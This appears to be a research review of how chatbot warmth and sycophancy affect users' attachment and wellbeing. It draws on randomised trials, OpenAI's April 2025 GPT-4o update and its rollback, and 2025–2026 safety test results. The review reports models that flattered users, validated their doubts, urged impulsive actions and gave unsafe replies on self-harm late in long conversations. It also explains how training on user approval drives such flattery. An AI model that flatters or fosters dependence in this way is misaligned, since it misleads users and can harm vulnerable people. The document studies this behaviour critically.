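*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied friendliness instead of agreement. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) to create five versions, from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed emotion, talked about itself and took a personal interest in the user. 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

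At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. They rated both as equally helpful throughout. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, so they would be measuring friendliness when it is most appealing.

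Attachment, by contrast, grew. People with a friendly version were sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points out of 100, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The pattern describes trends in questionnaire answers and isn't a diagnosis. A five-week study of 149 people, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, also found growing attachment among users of commercial products including ChatGPT and Gemini.

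Appeal and attachment both peaked when friendliness was at about half strength, and the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way from the unmodified Llama to the friendliest version, so making it somewhat friendlier would have increased attachment.

After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between the friendly and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. This rules out all but a very small average effect over that period. Giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations made no difference to wellbeing either. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

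Participants felt less understood as the month went on, whereas those in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood over time. The two teams used different questions and models, so their results are only roughly comparable, but people may stay satisfied for longer with a chatbot that agrees with them than with one that befriends them. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately in a single reply, and a trial that did the same for several weeks could test this.

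### What people were given and how much they used it

The randomised part of the OpenAI and MIT project is the trial closest to ordinary use of ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues gave participants special accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

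The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned some people personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, and others practical ones, such as learning to budget, and let the rest talk about anything. At the end, the researchers compared loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that resembles a compulsion.

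In their revised analysis of October 2025, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned voice or conversation type on these outcomes. In March 2025, by contrast, Phang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after controlling for time spent using ChatGPT. But participants chose how long to talk after they knew which version they had. If an engaging voice led lonely people to talk longer, voice and text users with equal hours would be different kinds of people, and comparing them would lose the benefit of random assignment.

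The assigned versions also differed less than their names imply. People in the voice groups could still type, and the text version showed more signs of affection towards users than even the engaging voice did. The trial had about 109 people in each combination of voice and conversation type, so it could have missed modest effects.

Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, whichever version of ChatGPT people had. The 10% of participants who used it most became less sociable, more dependent and more prone to problematic use. But participants weren't assigned to use it heavily, and those who were less sociable at the start tended to use it more. The link was also fairly weak, with time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed.

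*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year. It linked sustained companionship to less time spent with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. The same caution applies here because the study did not assign anyone to use the app either.

### The case that chatbots help

On average, participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were less lonely after four weeks than before. But every group used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether loneliness would have fallen without it.

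Better evidence of benefit comes from *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students at several institutions. Over a semester, loneliness fell faster among students who received an AI intervention than among those who did not. The intervention group's resilience also grew, while the other group's stayed level. Their positive feelings, such as calm, increased too, but there was less evidence that negative feelings eased. An intervention aimed at mental health may well do more good than a kind general assistant, so this result supports careful design more than warmth.

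General assistants seem to help in the moment. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood improved slightly more after talking to a friendly version of a chatbot than to a cold one, although this advantage shrank over the month. ChatGPT users surveyed by Phang and colleagues tended to agree that it helped them cope with difficult situations, but the survey included only people who chose to answer a pop-up. Ibrahim and colleagues note that many young people find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor. A small, temporary improvement could be worth having for someone who would otherwise tell nobody, and it might not show up in an average over thousands of mostly healthy adults.

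UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students who had just left home spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting another student reduced loneliness, but the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. Students exchanged only about eight to ten messages a day with either the other student or the chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot*. Since the other student was a stranger with no training in giving support, a chatbot that persuades lonely users to write to someone may help them more than one that only keeps them company.

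## Company changes to deployed models as evidence

Most experiments with people cover a few weeks and a few thousand participants. A company that updates its chatbot can change how it talks to hundreds of millions of people within a day or two. Such an update is a natural experiment, meaning that nobody arranged it as research but researchers can still compare what happened before and after.

Companies rarely change one thing at a time, which weakens this evidence. A new version may differ from the old one in its training data, reward signals, memory and system prompt. Nearly all users also get the new version at once, so there is no comparison group.

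### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By 27 April, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

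OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, three days later, described the training in more detail.

OpenAI builds a model update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other signals already scored each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and fit with the Model Spec. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

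A modest shift in the weight given to each training signal can make flattery more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 2 points above. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total and the user ratings 20%, the flattering reply is 0.4 points behind. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training now favors flattery. A signal that looks useful when tested separately could therefore cause trouble when combined with others.

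OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing the results, and those users seemed to like it. But no test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had not told the experts who try out each model by hand to look for it. Some of these experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

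### What the update shows about approval training

The sycophancy appeared with the update and stopped when OpenAI withdrew it, so the update very likely caused it. Someone who told ChatGPT on both 22 April and 26 April that a friend's silence proved everyone hated them could have got a sound answer the first time and agreement the second, with nothing in the conversation to explain the difference.

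It is much less certain which part of the update caused the sycophancy, because the rollback removed every part at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the thumbs data had likely amplified the problem. Training the same update again without that data would test its role, but OpenAI mentioned no such test in either of its explanations. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

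Even so, this is probably the closest thing to a public test of Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias towards agreement is worst when people rate replies to their own messages, as they do with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

User approval also affected the decision to release the model. The evidence is stronger on this point because OpenAI described its own reasoning. Some of its experts distrusted the model, but the company released it because users liked it.

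OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to counting experts' impressions as evidence of such problems.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the model menu. GPT-5 was noticeably less effusive. OpenAI reported that it was also less sycophantic (by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends) and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

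Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. On 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer by default, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its tests found no rise in sycophancy. GPT-5.1, released in November, was warmer again by default and offered more preset styles. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which brought new protests. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so this could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

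Protests are poor evidence of what users overall want, because satisfied users rarely write in. They also don't show what the protesters missed about GPT-4o. GPT-5 differed from it in both tone and judgement, so a person who called GPT-5 cold might have wanted kinder wording or a chatbot that took their side.

The adjustment of 15 August should be more informative, since OpenAI tried to change the model's tone without changing its judgement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports later tests in which the 15 August version met the company's standard in only 51% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance and 27% of those about delusions, psychosis or mania. But the addendum has no scores for the cooler version released eight days earlier, so an outsider can't tell from these figures whether the added warmth made the responses worse or they were already that bad.

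### Why a new model can look like a change of heart

When a company replaces a model, the user sees the same product name, screen and list of old chats. Stored notes usually carry over too, so the new model may mention a user's breakup as readily as the old one did.

Because so much else stays the same, a shorter or cooler answer looks like a change of mood in someone the user knows. A user who already believes that friends are drifting away may correctly notice the change in manner but wrongly conclude that they caused it by driving the chatbot away too.

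A company may change a deployed model without announcing it. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle and did not publicise it in advance. A model can also keep the same name after an update, as GPT-5.5 Instant did in May and June 2026.

A company can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. Someone talking to GPT-4o about work might therefore have found that the chatbot's manner changed just when they admitted how bad things were. The new model may well have given better advice, but a person who expects to be rejected could easily have taken the change as a rejection.

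### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but much later in the same exchange it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

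The company also described a failure that can happen in a short conversation. If a user who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock, ChatGPT might miss the danger or assume the user is being playful, and reinforce the idea by asking curious questions about it.

OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the problem exists, because a company has little reason to exaggerate such faults and OpenAI can examine far more long conversations than any outside team. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the problem happens, though. Digital Trends reports that at least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. OpenAI has denied responsibility in a wrongful-death case over a US teenager, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

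On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal responses, rated models' answers and gave advice. The company used detailed descriptions of sensitive conversations to train the model and track its performance. It estimates that in real traffic, inadequate responses became 65% less common in conversations about suicide, psychosis or mania, and about 80% less common where users showed signs of unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT.

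In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the new model that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is glad the user enjoys the conversation, and that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, not to replace them. The reply is friendly but still disagrees with the user about something that matters.

OpenAI also published results on conversations chosen for their difficulty:

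| | Automated test, 15 August version | Automated test, 3 October version | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% acceptable | 92% acceptable | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% acceptable | 91% acceptable | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% acceptable | 97% acceptable | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings suggest a smaller improvement than the automated tests do. In the first row, the failure rate measured by the automated grader fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. The two columns compare the new model with different predecessors, so they don't contradict each other. But the automated grader applied the same descriptions that OpenAI had used to teach the model, so its scores are more likely than the clinicians' to overstate the improvement. The clinicians' ratings were also imperfect,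 since they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses.

OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations, using realistic scenarios in which its models were likely to fail. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

### Notes that carry a warning

Several chats can look alarming together even when none does alone. OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or violence.

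In the cover-letter example, a stored note about low mood made the chatbot less willing to criticise. A safety summary instead uses memory to make the model more careful. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, so the added caution did not seem to make everyday chats worse.

In difficult cases involving suicide or self-harm, the company reports that safe responses increased by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% increase could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. They also don't cover users who feel abandoned but are in no danger, although such users are much more common among people who confide in a chatbot.

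### Test results from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, has unusually detailed results for long emotional conversations. OpenAI simulated realistic users who were designed to draw out bad replies. It tested each model at its lowest reasoning setting, the one most people use, and measured the share of replies that broke no safety policy. The last column of the table comes from a standard test, which grades only the final reply in a fixed conversation.

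| Replies within policy | Mental health, long conversations | Emotional reliance, long conversations | Self-harm, long conversations | Self-harm, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
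| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% | 93.4% |

The June update greatly improved responses about self-harm, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than half of that improvement. The share of replies that broke policy in long conversations about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Scores on the standard test barely changed, so a company that relied on it alone would have missed the decline.

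OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite this. It said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The release is in tension with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. The 2026 trials did look for harmful responses, whereas the 2025 ones mainly recorded what users liked. But conversations about suicide are rare, and a trial on ordinary traffic could easily include too few to detect a decline.

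In October 2026, Digital Trends, citing reporting by the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI said its newer models followed safety policy in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. No self-harm score in the August card is as high as 99%. The figure may describe a later model or a revised test, so it can't be treated as the next result in the table.

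Even with a 99% success rate per reply, a conversation with 60 replies would have a 45% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. At 86%, a failure would be almost certain. Real failures probably cluster, because one bad reply makes another more likely. Fewer conversations would then go wrong, but those that did would contain several bad replies. Ordinary users are also less determined than adversarial simulated ones, and OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent normal traffic.

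OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant improvement in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intent. Independent tests by Transluce also found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis.

There is less information about the newest models. Mowshowitz quotes highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) on cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, alignment and monitoring, but none gives results for long emotional conversations. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents the two models as tools for work. In a review of the system card for Claude Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz notes some decline on measures of harmlessness, though most scores remained very high. This finding is too general to show how Claude treats someone who has been confiding in it for hours.

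### Stated aims for warmth, honesty and dependence

Companies also publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Outsiders can use these to check whether a change in a model's manner breaks the company's rules.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to the idea of stable character. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt its tone to the setting and even take on other personas, as an actor does, while its values and personality stay the same. Claude should not tell even white lies, which is a stricter standard of honesty than most people expect of their friends. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the people it talks to, but not to flatter them or encourage them to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it and should also help the person find support elsewhere.

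Since its October 2026 revision, OpenAI's Model Spec has treated tone more as a matter of user preference. The two companies want much the same thing on dependence. In 2025, OpenAI made it explicit that its models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI adds that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

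Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app mostly cover what answers should not contain, such as encouragement of self-harm, and balance on contested subjects. They describe Gemini's character in much less detail. If Gemini grew steadily more intimate during a conversation about a breakup, it would be harder to use these guidelines to show that something had gone wrong.

Anthropic intends warmth to be part of its model's character, so the company has to decide how much warmth is good for people. If warmth is a setting, a lonely user can turn it up, and the model's judgement has to stay sound at every level the product offers. The experiments with models trained to be warmer suggest that this is difficult, and OpenAI would have to test each setting separately to know whether it had succeeded.

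Models don't always meet the aims their companies publish. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships in March and April 2026, after it had released the constitution. But critics can still judge a company against such documents. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so the company could hardly defend GPT-4o's new manner as a matter of taste.
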